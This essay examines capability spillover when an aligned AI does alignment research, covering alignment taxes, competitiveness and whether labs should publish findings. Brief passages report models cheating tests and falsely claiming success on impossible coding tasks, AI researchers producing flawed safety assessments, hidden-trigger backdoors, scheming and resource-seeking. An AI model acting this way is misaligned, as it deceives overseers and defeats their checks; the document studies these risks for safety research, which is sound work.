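# Capability spillover when an aligned AI system does alignment research

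## Using a costly aligned system to make alignment cheaper, and what rivals can learn from it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Humans have done most alignment research so far, but several AI laboratories now plan to hand much of it to AI systems. One version of the plan begins with an aligned system that is expensive to build or run. Its developer accepts the expense because the system will do alignment research that should make later aligned systems cheap. A system that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research is called an automated alignment researcher.

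The same results can unintentionally help rivals, meaning any other developers of frontier models, whatever their attitude to safety. Tools for looking inside a model, methods for training it and knowledge of how it generalizes are useful for building more capable models as well as safer ones. Published alignment research may make a rival's models more capable before it makes them safer, so the developer that owns the automated researcher has to decide what to publish and what to keep private.

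### Why alignment proposals have to be competitive

A safe design does little good if developers pass it over for an unsafe one. Hubinger (2020) points out that doing nothing would pass any safety test but leave the world as exposed as before. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* is therefore his assessment of each proposal on competitiveness as well as alignment. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the leading developer's present capability. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

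How much each kind of competitiveness matters depends on how AI development unfolds. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes performance, cost and date. In one scenario he describes, an AI system improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a project that finishes 100 days later loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In a slower scenario, AI systems take over the economy across several decades, so the date hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome.

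Several recent papers take competitive pressure among AI developers for granted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how training data shapes a model's later conduct, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and reduces general capability only slightly, and claims that its own method meets both conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares techniques by how they can fail. Two of those with the fewest failure modes are Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without acting in it, and iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. Both are costly, and the paper predicts that private laboratories will reject them for fear of falling behind.

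The laboratories' record is more mixed than that. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with his own list, which included delaying a model and declining to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making those choices. So developers sometimes make sacrifices for caution, but at least one of the more cautious developers also believes that safety depends on its position in the race.

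### The alignment tax

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses the need for competitiveness as a limit on the alignment tax. This tax is the lost performance, extra development effort or delay in deployment that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. According to the LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system if the tax is zero. At the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. For anything in between, the entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two responses, finding the will to pay the tax or doing research to reduce it. The plan described here combines them, since one developer pays a high tax early to reduce the tax on everything that follows.

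Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs worse. Researchers usually report the gap in benchmark points. Leike prefers to measure how much more inference compute (the computing used to run a model rather than train it) the aligned model needs to reach Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. This measure converts a loss of quality into a sum of money. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one (best-of-2) uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. His other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, which he puts at 40%. Counting only the additional answers, as in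 the first example, gives 30%.

The development tax covers engineering, human labelers, compute and researchers' time. Leike guesses that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that spending does not depend on the model's size.

The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and reusing data and code later cut it to about three. Leike does not expect this reduction to last, because developers will need new methods once models take on work that people struggle to evaluate.

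Measurements of the performance tax conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss. One experiment it cites trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the safer of the two resulting models lost more general ability. Another found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human feedback. Merging models reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that this type of evidence does not justify assuming an unavoidable loss, because the studies measure different things under particular training and test conditions.

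The alignment tax can be negative, meaning that aligning a system makes it more useful or cheaper than its unaligned counterpart. Leike gives the example of InstructGPT. On average, people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That comparison leaves out any legitimate requests that a safety filter would refuse, and it concerns following ordinary instructions, where alignment and usefulness are nearly the same. It provides little evidence about the alignment tax for a system whose work its users cannot check.

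Even a modest alignment tax can hurt a company on the open market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. Leike thought that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. Scripps News, in *AI is now building its own successor* (2026), reported that Anthropic devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, which is close to Leike's figure. A less careful rival could skip this monitoring, which is only part of the work of making a system safe.

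### Why a researcher can cost more than a product

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Daniel Filan that an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete for customers. He said it only has to be useful to the laboratory that runs it, and that the alternative, hiring more people, is slow. The laboratory can therefore accept methods that make the system less capable. For example, it might break the research into small, well-specified tasks and train the system on human judgments of each step, even if training on final results alone would produce a more capable researcher.

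Leike illustrates how large a tax this approach can tolerate. Suppose that each new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and that an untaxed AI system could do it for 1% of what the new model costs to develop. A 1,000% tax on that system would add ten times the original cost, bringing the work to 1% + 10%, or 11% of the model's development cost. That is a tolerable research budget, although the same tax would make a commercial product uncompetitive.

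The 1% figure is an example, but the argument depends mostly on it. If the work took 10% of the development cost before tax, the same tax would raise it to 110%, more than the cost of developing the new model. Leike adds that the performance tax on the next generation must not be much higher than on the current one, because otherwise the taxes compound. If the first aligned system costs eleven times as much to run as an unaligned equivalent, and the method it discovers makes its successor eleven times more expensive again, the successor costs 121 times as much to run as an unaligned one. Alignment work that would have taken 1% of the following model's budget then takes 121%. The plan therefore works only if the research succeeds at its main task of keeping the tax down.

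Leike also considers the possibility that a single solution works at every level of capability. Finding it would be a one-time expense. The total cost, including the tax, would only have to stay below what humanity could raise in time, so the tax would make little difference unless the untaxed cost was already close to that limit. Depending on the figures, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable.

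High monetary costs are easier to handle than delays. Leike still requires alignment to keep pace with capabilities, because otherwise developers would have to slow down or pause together, which he expects to be very hard to arrange. He therefore advises concentrating on lowering the development and time-to-deployment taxes. In Hubinger's terms, the plan relaxes the requirement for performance competitiveness but still requires training competitiveness. A developer with a year's lead can spend some months on a slow and careful system, but one with a lead of a few weeks probably can't.

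### From a minimal viable product to Superalignment

In 2022 Leike called the goal a minimal viable product for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He meant an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be a full solution to alignment or smarter than the best human experts.

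In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith defends the goal of building an aligned AI researcher at the level of top human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people can build the superintelligence on their own, they can also build the researcher and then have its help. People might also need the researcher's help to build an aligned superintelligence at all. Carlsmith is less confident that the help would arrive in time, or that developers would give the AI's research enough compute, money and staff.

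One objection is that the goal assumes what it is meant to deliver. Filan argued to Leike that a system capable of original alignment research must be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment, which is a worrying combination. If developers can already align such a system, it is unclear what remains for it to solve. Leike answered that the order in which models acquire these skills is an empirical question, and that a system can be very useful on short tasks without pursuing long-run goals. This reply is fair for running experiments but weaker for deciding which experiments matter, and Leike wanted to automate 99% or more of the tasks. A commenter on the forum copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment* took a middle position, calling help from early AI systems extremely important but listing the many ways delegation can fail as a reason to do alignment research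 in advance.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and its first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It planned to train the researcher with AI systems that helped people judge difficult work, and to inspect the researcher's behavior and internals for problems. It would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. The team has since collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts.

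AI labs now run early versions of such a system. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models search for better ways to supervise strong models. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), it then had them search for training fixes to ten kinds of alignment failure.

### What a rival can learn

Capability spillover occurs when one developer's alignment research helps a rival build stronger models. The rival may benefit from a tool, a method or a piece of knowledge.

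For example, interpretability tools let researchers examine a model's internal workings. Hubinger discusses using them to check a model for deception before release, so that its developers can discard it and start again if they find any. An engineer who isn't looking for deception could use the same tools to find where a model's reasoning goes wrong on a programming task, and then train the fault away.

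Training methods carry over more directly. The procedure behind InstructGPT was alignment research meant to make a model better at doing what people asked, and it did. People also preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, an advantage any company selling a language model would want.

An insight into generalization, or how a model applies its training to new situations, can be just as useful to a rival. Anthropic says its first experiment with automated researchers looked for effective ways for weak models to teach stronger ones. Alignment researchers want this because humans will one day be the weaker supervisors. A developer short of expert labels could use the same knowledge to get more ability out of a strong model with cheap, imperfect labels.

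In each case the rival learns something that it can apply to its own models. Theft and copying instead transfer the product. A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model at its present strength without understanding how it was made. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security staff at major laboratories think the Chinese state has probably penetrated those laboratories already, though his account is secondhand. Copying by distillation needs no break-in, since the copier trains a new model on an existing model's answers. In *AI #193* (2026), Mowshowitz names a model called Astra as the new favorite target of fraudulent distillation. Better security and tighter control of accounts are the defenses against theft and distillation, but they don't stop rivals from learning from papers the laboratory itself has put online.

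Publishing an alignment finding may raise a rival's capability frontier (the level of capability it has reached), its safety range (the level up to which it can build and use systems safely), or both. Leike wants alignment progress shared freely, and if the safety range rises at least as fast as the frontier, sharing leaves the rival no more dangerous than before. If the frontier rises faster, the finding helps the rival build systems that it cannot yet make safe. It also shortens the lead that the first developer was relying on to do its own slow and expensive alignment work. Withholding the finding has a drawback too, because a rival that never sees it still faces the full alignment tax and has a strong commercial reason to skip the work.

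## The case for publishing what the system finds

People who favor open release start from the possibility that a developer could carry out the plan perfectly and still end up in danger. Suppose its automated researcher discovers how to align powerful models with almost no extra resources, and the developer keeps the method private. If a rival without the method skips the resource-intensive work of alignment and releases an unsafe system, the harm reaches everyone, including the developer that kept the method private.

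### Safety for one developer is not enough

A made-up example shows how little the leader can achieve alone. Five developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a catastrophically unsafe system, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. If the leader cuts its own risk to zero and shares nothing, the total falls only to 34%. If it also publishes its method and the other four use it to halve their risk, the total falls to about 19%.

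In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that aligned systems may have to compete in a market, but that progress on alignment should not be a competition. He thinks researchers should share that progress freely because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned with humanity. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which he wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, was slightly more guarded. They thought alignment might be hard enough to need all of humanity working together, and they wanted every developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to use the best alignment techniques available. They committed OpenAI to sharing its alignment research "when it's safe to do so", but gave no test for deciding when that is.

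Publishing could ease a weakness that critics saw in OpenAI's plan. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* notes that OpenAI would have to finish nearly every step before anyone else built an unaligned AGI. According to *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike must therefore believe either that the alignment tax is very small or that OpenAI will have a large lead. Publishing lowers the tax for other developers too, which gives them less reason to build an unaligned system.

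In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Holden Karnofsky considers a similar situation, in which a company called Magma is six months to two years ahead of its competitors. Once Magma has powerful, aligned systems, the main remaining threat is that someone less cautious will deploy a misaligned one. Karnofsky therefore wants Magma to keep making alignment cheaper and easier, and to offer the results to others around the world. Even before then, he wants it to publish evidence about whether misalignment is a real danger and which methods work against it. Knowing where misalignment comes from might lead even an incautious developer to change how it trains its models.

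Economists would call safety of this kind a public good, meaning that no one can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Markets supply too little of such goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI companies, which bear the full cost of their safety measures but get only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to spend less and rely on the others. The paper also distinguishes the good itself, a world with safe AI, from the tools that help provide it. Unlike the good itself, a tool such as a training method is easy for a laboratory to keep from its rivals. If it does, the world gets less safety than the laboratory's research could have provided.

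The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War, as Ding (2024) recounts in *Keep your enemies safer*. This is a precedent for helping an adversary avoid accidents, but it does not go as far as Leike's position, because the two governments chose what to tell each other rather than publishing to the world. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), whose contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, concludes that the risks and benefits of cooperating on AI safety depend on the area of research.

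The main objection to the public-good argument is that the tools may do more than provide safety. Blomquist and colleagues use the term safety-capability entanglement for cases where work on a safety measure also advances capabilities, or where the measure needs an advanced model to run. In the five-developer example, the benefit of publishing disappears if the same paper helps four more developers reach dangerous capabilities, because eight rivals with a 5% risk each bring the total risk back to 34%.

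*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a formal model of a technology race to examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A published finding that helps it catch up could therefore bring the dangerous deployment forward. The finding might still be worth releasing if it also makes the deployment much safer.

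Free release also gives away findings that the leader could have traded. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one line of technology in exchange for some of the leader's other findings. The pact can enforce itself because each side would lose by breaking it. A leader that has already put its discoveries online has less to offer. The public-good argument is therefore a strong reason to get inexpensive alignment methods to rivals, but a weaker reason to publish every finding unconditionally.

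### Checking research that an AI wrote

Publication also lets people outside the laboratory find mistakes. The 2022 plan depended on this kind of checking, because OpenAI expected its human researchers to review more and more alignment work done by AI. It believed evaluating such research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. In one of its experiments, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws. But a summary is much easier to check than a claim that a new model is safe.

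Several researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that reviewing will stay easy. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems doing research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even without intending sabotage. Nobody can directly measure whether a powerful model would behave well in a situation where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful model. People make systematic errors in such judgments, and AI systems trained on human approval learn to satisfy the people who make those errors.

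As a result, the errors that survive are likely to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing. Some will also be unlike human errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 claims success in 29% of samples.

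Errors can also accumulate across many papers. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each offering evidence that its successor is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. The ten results provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Copies of a single model are especially likely to repeat an assumption, since they share weights and training data. Outsiders who use other models and methods have a better chance of noticing the assumption.

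In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a false result. In alignment, that later experiment may be the deployment of a misaligned system. Finding the mistake early is therefore valuable, and early publication gives more people time to look for it.

Outside review has limits, some of which follow from the same paper. Human reviewers share biases wherever they work, so approval from a hundred readers may provide much less assurance than a hundred independent checks. AI systems can also produce research faster than people can read it, and some arguments about very advanced systems may be too difficult for any human to follow. If rivals adopt a flawed method before anyone finds the flaw, the error spreads to their models, along with unwarranted confidence.

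Scrutiny doesn't always require publication. A laboratory could give independent auditors its code, data and failed experiments under a confidentiality agreement, which might reveal more than a polished paper would. Open release does keep the laboratory from choosing who examines the work. But most of the readers best equipped to repeat an experiment on a frontier model work for other frontier developers, and they are also the best placed to use the result for capabilities.

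### What closed doors cost

A laboratory that withholds a finding may say it is preventing capability spillover, but it can also have commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) uses the term "safety hoarding" to mean holding back important safety work for commercial gain. A laboratory may want corporate customers to regard it as the only safe supplier. It may expect stricter laws and want to be the first company able to comply. If a technique makes a model more useful, for example by stopping it from gaming its training objective, the laboratory may not want competitors to have it.

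Embarrassment can have the same effect. A laboratory invites bad press if it publishes a serious problem without a solution, and if it publishes a solution whose alignment tax it considers too high for deployment, people may ask why it isn't using it. This motive matters a great deal for the plan discussed here because an automated researcher's first working methods may well carry a high alignment tax. Outsiders could find ways to lower that tax, but only if they know the methods exist.

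Withholding a safety technique does the most direct harm when another developer releases a model that the technique would have made safer. Other developers also spend time and compute repeating work that someone else has finished. Independent researchers have to guess what the laboratories are doing, and may neglect an obvious problem because they assume a laboratory is working on it. And if a less careful company builds advanced AI first, it does so without the best safety methods.

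The evidence for deliberate hoarding is limited. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that frontier laboratories keep some safety research internal, but much less certainty about why. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on existential risk does get published. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled meeting resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Most of the unpublished work probably has ordinary explanations. Good papers take a long time to write, and engineers may consider small improvements to a known method too minor to report.

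The self-driving-car industry offers clearer evidence of the motive. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry for a 2025 study of why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and some worried that shared data would reveal how a company built its machine-learning models. These companies have an especially strong incentive to keep safety knowledge to themselves, because they must show that their cars are safe before putting them on the road. AI companies face no comparable requirement for most of their products.

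One reader of the post questioned whether customers would reward a laboratory for reducing catastrophic risk. A customer bears only a tiny share of the risk of human extinction and has little reason to pay one supplier more for lowering it. If that is right, the commercial motive applies mainly to everyday reliability, and a laboratory gives up little by publishing work that is relevant only to catastrophic risk. The author replied that everyday reliability and catastrophic risk are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorized tasks costs its owner money and is also a warning sign of something worse.

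Secrecy may even have some benefits. When a laboratory can't borrow its competitors' safety research, it has to hire its own team, which may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully. It also has less money left to spend on capabilities. This defense of secrecy is weak if the laboratory does without safety research instead, which a high alignment tax encourages. Another reader raised a more serious objection, pointing out that much of the laboratories' safety research concerns scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge. The same methods can help train more capable models. The author accepted that such findings may need protection and suggested that a trusted intermediary could decide which details are safe to share.

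The hoarding argument is therefore most persuasive as a reason to distrust a laboratory that decides for itself what to withhold. A company that calls a finding too dangerous to release may be right, but it usually also profits from keeping the finding secret.

### Methods that pay for themselves

Some capability spillover may help safety techniques spread, although the arguments so far have counted it as a drawback of publishing. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) assumes that the economic pressure toward more capable AI is too strong to stop. It argues that the most useful alignment technique would therefore make a model both safer and more capable, because developers who left it out would fall behind their competitors. A technique with zero alignment tax, which makes a model safer without changing its capabilities, would give them no such reason to adopt it. The post's main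 example of a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train InstructGPT and is now used by every major laboratory.

Many alignment researchers seem comfortable with the overlap between alignment and capabilities work. The post describes a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers. About 70% disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities than they were. However, these questions were about which research to do, so someone could support a project of this kind and still want to keep its results private.

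A related argument concerns alignment windfalls, which are investments that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to improve its finances within three to twelve months. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, offers its own product as an example. The product breaks research tasks into small steps that people can inspect, partly because customers stake their reputations on the answers. For Elicit, the work that makes the product transparent is largely the same work that makes it worth buying. Companies can only choose methods they know about, so publishing a windfall gives them a profitable reason to be safer without new regulation.

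But a company may adopt only the profitable part of a published finding. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* described an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Its developer could have it check whether the action is ethical, whether it will work, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether it will work, so the ethical check still carries a small positive alignment tax. A rival that reads about the design can leave that check out. The post's reply was that in some techniques, including RLHF, the gain in capability is part of how the technique works. The commenter had already doubted this, arguing that a model whose raters rewarded only helpfulness, not harmlessness, would probably be even more capable.

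A second commenter pointed out that alignment research can make models more useful on average while a safe transformative AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one, so the alignment tax that matters most is still positive. Another argued that RLHF makes the problem worse because it teaches models to avoid only those actions that people can recognize as bad. Developers then see fewer warning signs and may think they have made more progress than they have. The post defends RLHF on the grounds that, without it, models would readily tell anyone how to make anthrax. Preventing this is a real benefit, but it addresses misuse by people and doesn't show whether a model has hidden goals of its own.

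It is also unclear how much an aligned automated researcher adds if the methods it finds pay for themselves. Companies already have a strong incentive to look for training methods that improve their products, and humans developed RLHF without such a system. An automated researcher might find these methods sooner, or find ones that a company planning only a few months ahead would miss. But its owner accepted a high alignment tax to solve problems that the market neglects. That tax is hard to justify if the system mostly discovers what rivals were about to discover anyway.

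Fixing the failures that matter most seems less likely to produce windfalls. A model may behave well in ordinary use but have been trained, by accident or design, to misbehave when a rare trigger appears. Finding that trigger does nothing for a customer who never encounters it. An AI system that acquires resources and influence beyond its task may even be worth more to its owner in the short term than one that doesn't. In both cases safety costs money now, and the only benefit is preventing a later disaster.

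Recent work with automated researchers suggests that alignment findings can be useful without greatly increasing or reducing a model's general capability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for training methods to fix ten kinds of failure, including deceiving users, flattering them and complying with attempts to bypass safeguards. The AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, found methods that reduced the failures while largely preserving general capability. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not worked on and to models up to 4.7 times the size of the one used in the search. The best methods could also outperform ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. However, each human had up to eight hours to develop a single idea, while the agents could keep improving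 their methods against benchmarks.

Methods like these may be among the best candidates for release. A rival that adopted them would lose little capability, and they appear to transfer to larger models. Yet they don't clearly improve the product, so a rival with no interest in safety would have little reason to look for them itself. Publication could make them easy enough to adopt that the rival would use them out of ordinary concern about reputation or regulation. But as the paper's title indicates, they address failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure. The result is much weaker evidence about failures for which nobody has a reliable test.

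Windfalls also bring back the problem of hoarding, because a company that finds a method both safer and more profitable has a strong reason to keep it secret for as long as it can. Commercial laboratories are therefore least willing to publish the findings that would spread most easily.

### Publishing by default

Some researchers think spillover gets too much attention. In 2023, several people in the field gave their opinions on whether to publish work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out the computations inside it. One of them, identified only as Richard, thought publishing almost all of this work was straightforwardly good. He ranked the risk so far below other worries that he suspected objectors were following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities rather than weighing the likely effects.

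Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also favored openness, but for different reasons. He thought understanding models was probably crucial for alignment and that the field was not yet good at it. He wanted the field to grow, with help from academics and others outside the alignment community, including people excited about building more capable AI. A strict rule of doing no harm would make that impossible. He also thought it too difficult, and too paralyzing, to estimate whether a basic insight might help someone improve a model several steps later.

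He did propose one test for individual results, which is whether a finding would directly help someone working on capabilities in a way that adds nothing to the understanding of models. He expected the test to matter less than the choice of project, since research that would do direct harm if published is usually not worth doing. He especially wanted newcomers to stop worrying, because a first project is unlikely to produce a real capability advance by accident.

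The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't screen out the hardest cases. A discovery that greatly improves both understanding and capabilities passes, however much it helps a rival. Nanda expects such discoveries if interpretability succeeds, because he thinks its value for alignment and for capabilities will rise together. He still thinks the field is far better on balance than most capabilities research.

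Nanda also assumes a small community of people who choose their projects with some care and produce results slowly. His reassurance to beginners doesn't apply to an automated researcher that can outperform experienced humans on some tasks. Such a system may also run thousands of experiments toward whatever goal its developer sets, and nobody may think about harms until the results are in. Whether to publish a particular finding, which Nanda considered a secondary decision, then becomes much more important.

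## The case for keeping it within a trusted circle

Nanda expects interpretability research to become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for alignment, but he would still publish most of it. Other contributors to the same 2023 discussion shared his expectation but concluded that if the best findings are also the ones that help a rival most, researchers should show them only to people they trust.

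### Why a harmless record may not last

In 2023, supporters of publication could point out that interpretability research had done little to advance capabilities. One contributor, identified only as Lucius, thought this was because the research was still so weak. He estimated that properly aligning a model and detecting deception in it would take a much deeper understanding than anyone had. By his estimate, researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without automated optimization to set its weights, and have it perform about as well as OpenAI's early model GPT-2.

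Anyone who understood models that well could probably improve them too. Lucius saw little sign that current architectures, which engineers had found mostly by guesswork, were close to the best that existing hardware and data allow. He therefore expected this level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. The discussion's organizers agreed that the more useful research is for alignment, the more useful it probably is for capabilities, in proportion. They added that a few publishing decisions will have most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers are poor evidence that a major one will be harmless.

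Rising costs may also lead laboratories to want more from interpretability. Apart from increasing scale, engineers have made much of their progress by tinkering with a model's design and keeping whatever worked. As models grow, each trial costs more, so an explanation of why a design works becomes more valuable to a company that can afford fewer trials.

Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that many interpretability techniques have the opposite effect. For example, forcing a model to pass information through a narrow bottleneck can make the model easier to understand but worse at its task. Rivals gain no capability from such techniques, and Casper thought publishing them might be especially important. Proportionality is thus more plausible for tools that explain an existing model than for methods that simplify a model to make it explainable.

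Even where a tool's usefulness for capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, that doesn't settle whether to publish it. Suppose a new tool is ten times as useful as an old one for both. Releasing it would then do ten times the net good, or ten times the net harm, that releasing the old one did. Anyone arguing for restriction therefore also has to show that a typical release helps capabilities more than it helps safety.

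### Who would use the finding

Opponents of publication argue that far more people are ready to use a finding for capabilities than for safety, and that those people have more money and employers who can sell the result. A safety team may need months to turn a new insight into a reliable test, while a much larger engineering department uses the same insight to look for a way to make training cheaper.

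But one participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that the same imbalance can support publication. Suppose that capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by more than ten to one. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would grow by less than 10%. Their safety work should speed up capabilities by even less, since it does so only by accident. Secrecy that halved the pace of safety research would therefore set safety back far more than it slowed capabilities.

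The calculation depends on accidental discoveries being no more valuable than deliberate ones. That is reasonable on average, but may not hold for a rare insight that nobody in the larger group was close to finding. The participant accepted this exception in principle but doubted that it had occurred. The comparison of numbers is therefore a good argument against keeping everything secret, but a weaker one against keeping a few exceptional findings secret.

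Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the scarcest resource is time rather than people. Some alignment work, such as observing how current models behave, can go faster with more researchers. Other work has to happen in sequence because each new theory depends on the one before. In his simplified example, alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and AGI is 26 years away. Research that brings AGI forward by two years then leads to disaster, even if it also completes 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

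An automated researcher might get through the sequential steps faster than people could. But Soares's example still shows why a finding can do harm on balance even if it saves more hours of alignment work than of capabilities work.

### The lead pays for the safety work

A developer that relies on a slow, expensive aligned system has a particular reason to protect its lead, because capability spillover shortens the time the developer has for safety work.

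In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a developer who has a working AI system but needs another six months to design, install and test its controls. A developer with a comfortable lead can take the six months. If several rivals are close behind, one may go first, and in a large enough group at least one will probably proceed without adequate safeguards. A close race also rules out safety methods that reduce performance. A developer far ahead can use a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one while looking for better methods, and the automated alignment plan proposes nearly the same thing.

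Bostrom was mostly concerned with openness about algorithms, source code and scientific results. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good, at least if it does not spill over too much" into other kinds of openness. If the proportionality claim is right, some of the most valuable techniques will spill over too much to meet his condition. For example, a laboratory that publishes a detailed explanation of how its model reasons is publishing both a safety technique and a scientific result.

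Faster competition also shortens the time an automated researcher is useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, developers can use AI systems at any given level of capability for only half as long before better ones replace them. That halves the time they have for safety research with systems they already know how to control. Fierce competition also encourages them to assign more of their people and AI systems to capabilities work.

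The argument from preserving a lead supports secrecy only for a developer that will use the time to be careful. *Against racing to AGI* argues against racing to stay ahead, even for a responsible country or company, because racing weakens the safety research that was supposed to make the lead worthwhile. Suppose a developer has an eight-month lead, and sharing a finding would cut it to five. If the developer withholds the finding and spends all eight months building a more capable model, secrecy has preserved its lead but added no time for safety work.

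### Closing the research

If he had what he called magic coordination powers, Soares would prefer a large interpretability community closed to the rest of the world. Its members would share their work freely with each other and promise not to use it for capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. He acknowledged that closure hampers research. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

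In 2023, Soares guessed that interpretability was not yet near insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth, so he did not want to close all of it at once. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to matter, it would find serious capability improvements before it solved alignment, and he thought it would need to go private before that point.

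Bostrom considers a similar sequence, in which a project could start open and close later. Early openness does little harm, because knowledge released long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway. But if a developer can reverse its openness policy, the policy doesn't guarantee that the developer will share the benefits of advanced AI. Somebody also has to recognize when to close. Lucius wanted researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements in advance, because doing this near the end would use up time when it was most valuable.

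A LessWrong post took a stricter view, calling for people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI. Its author wanted researchers to consider whether a finding would help alignment more than capabilities, and thought it almost never would. The author argued that a design for an aligned system may be only a few changes away from an unaligned one, so someone who copied it carelessly could build the dangerous version. The author also suspected that alignment researchers are better than capabilities researchers at working out what they need, and so gain less from other people's insights. The author therefore wanted researchers to share their work privately with trusted colleagues, or keep it to themselves if they had none. The author made an exception for most work on which goals to give an AI system, rather than how to instill them, but thought an irresponsible company could misuse even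 that.

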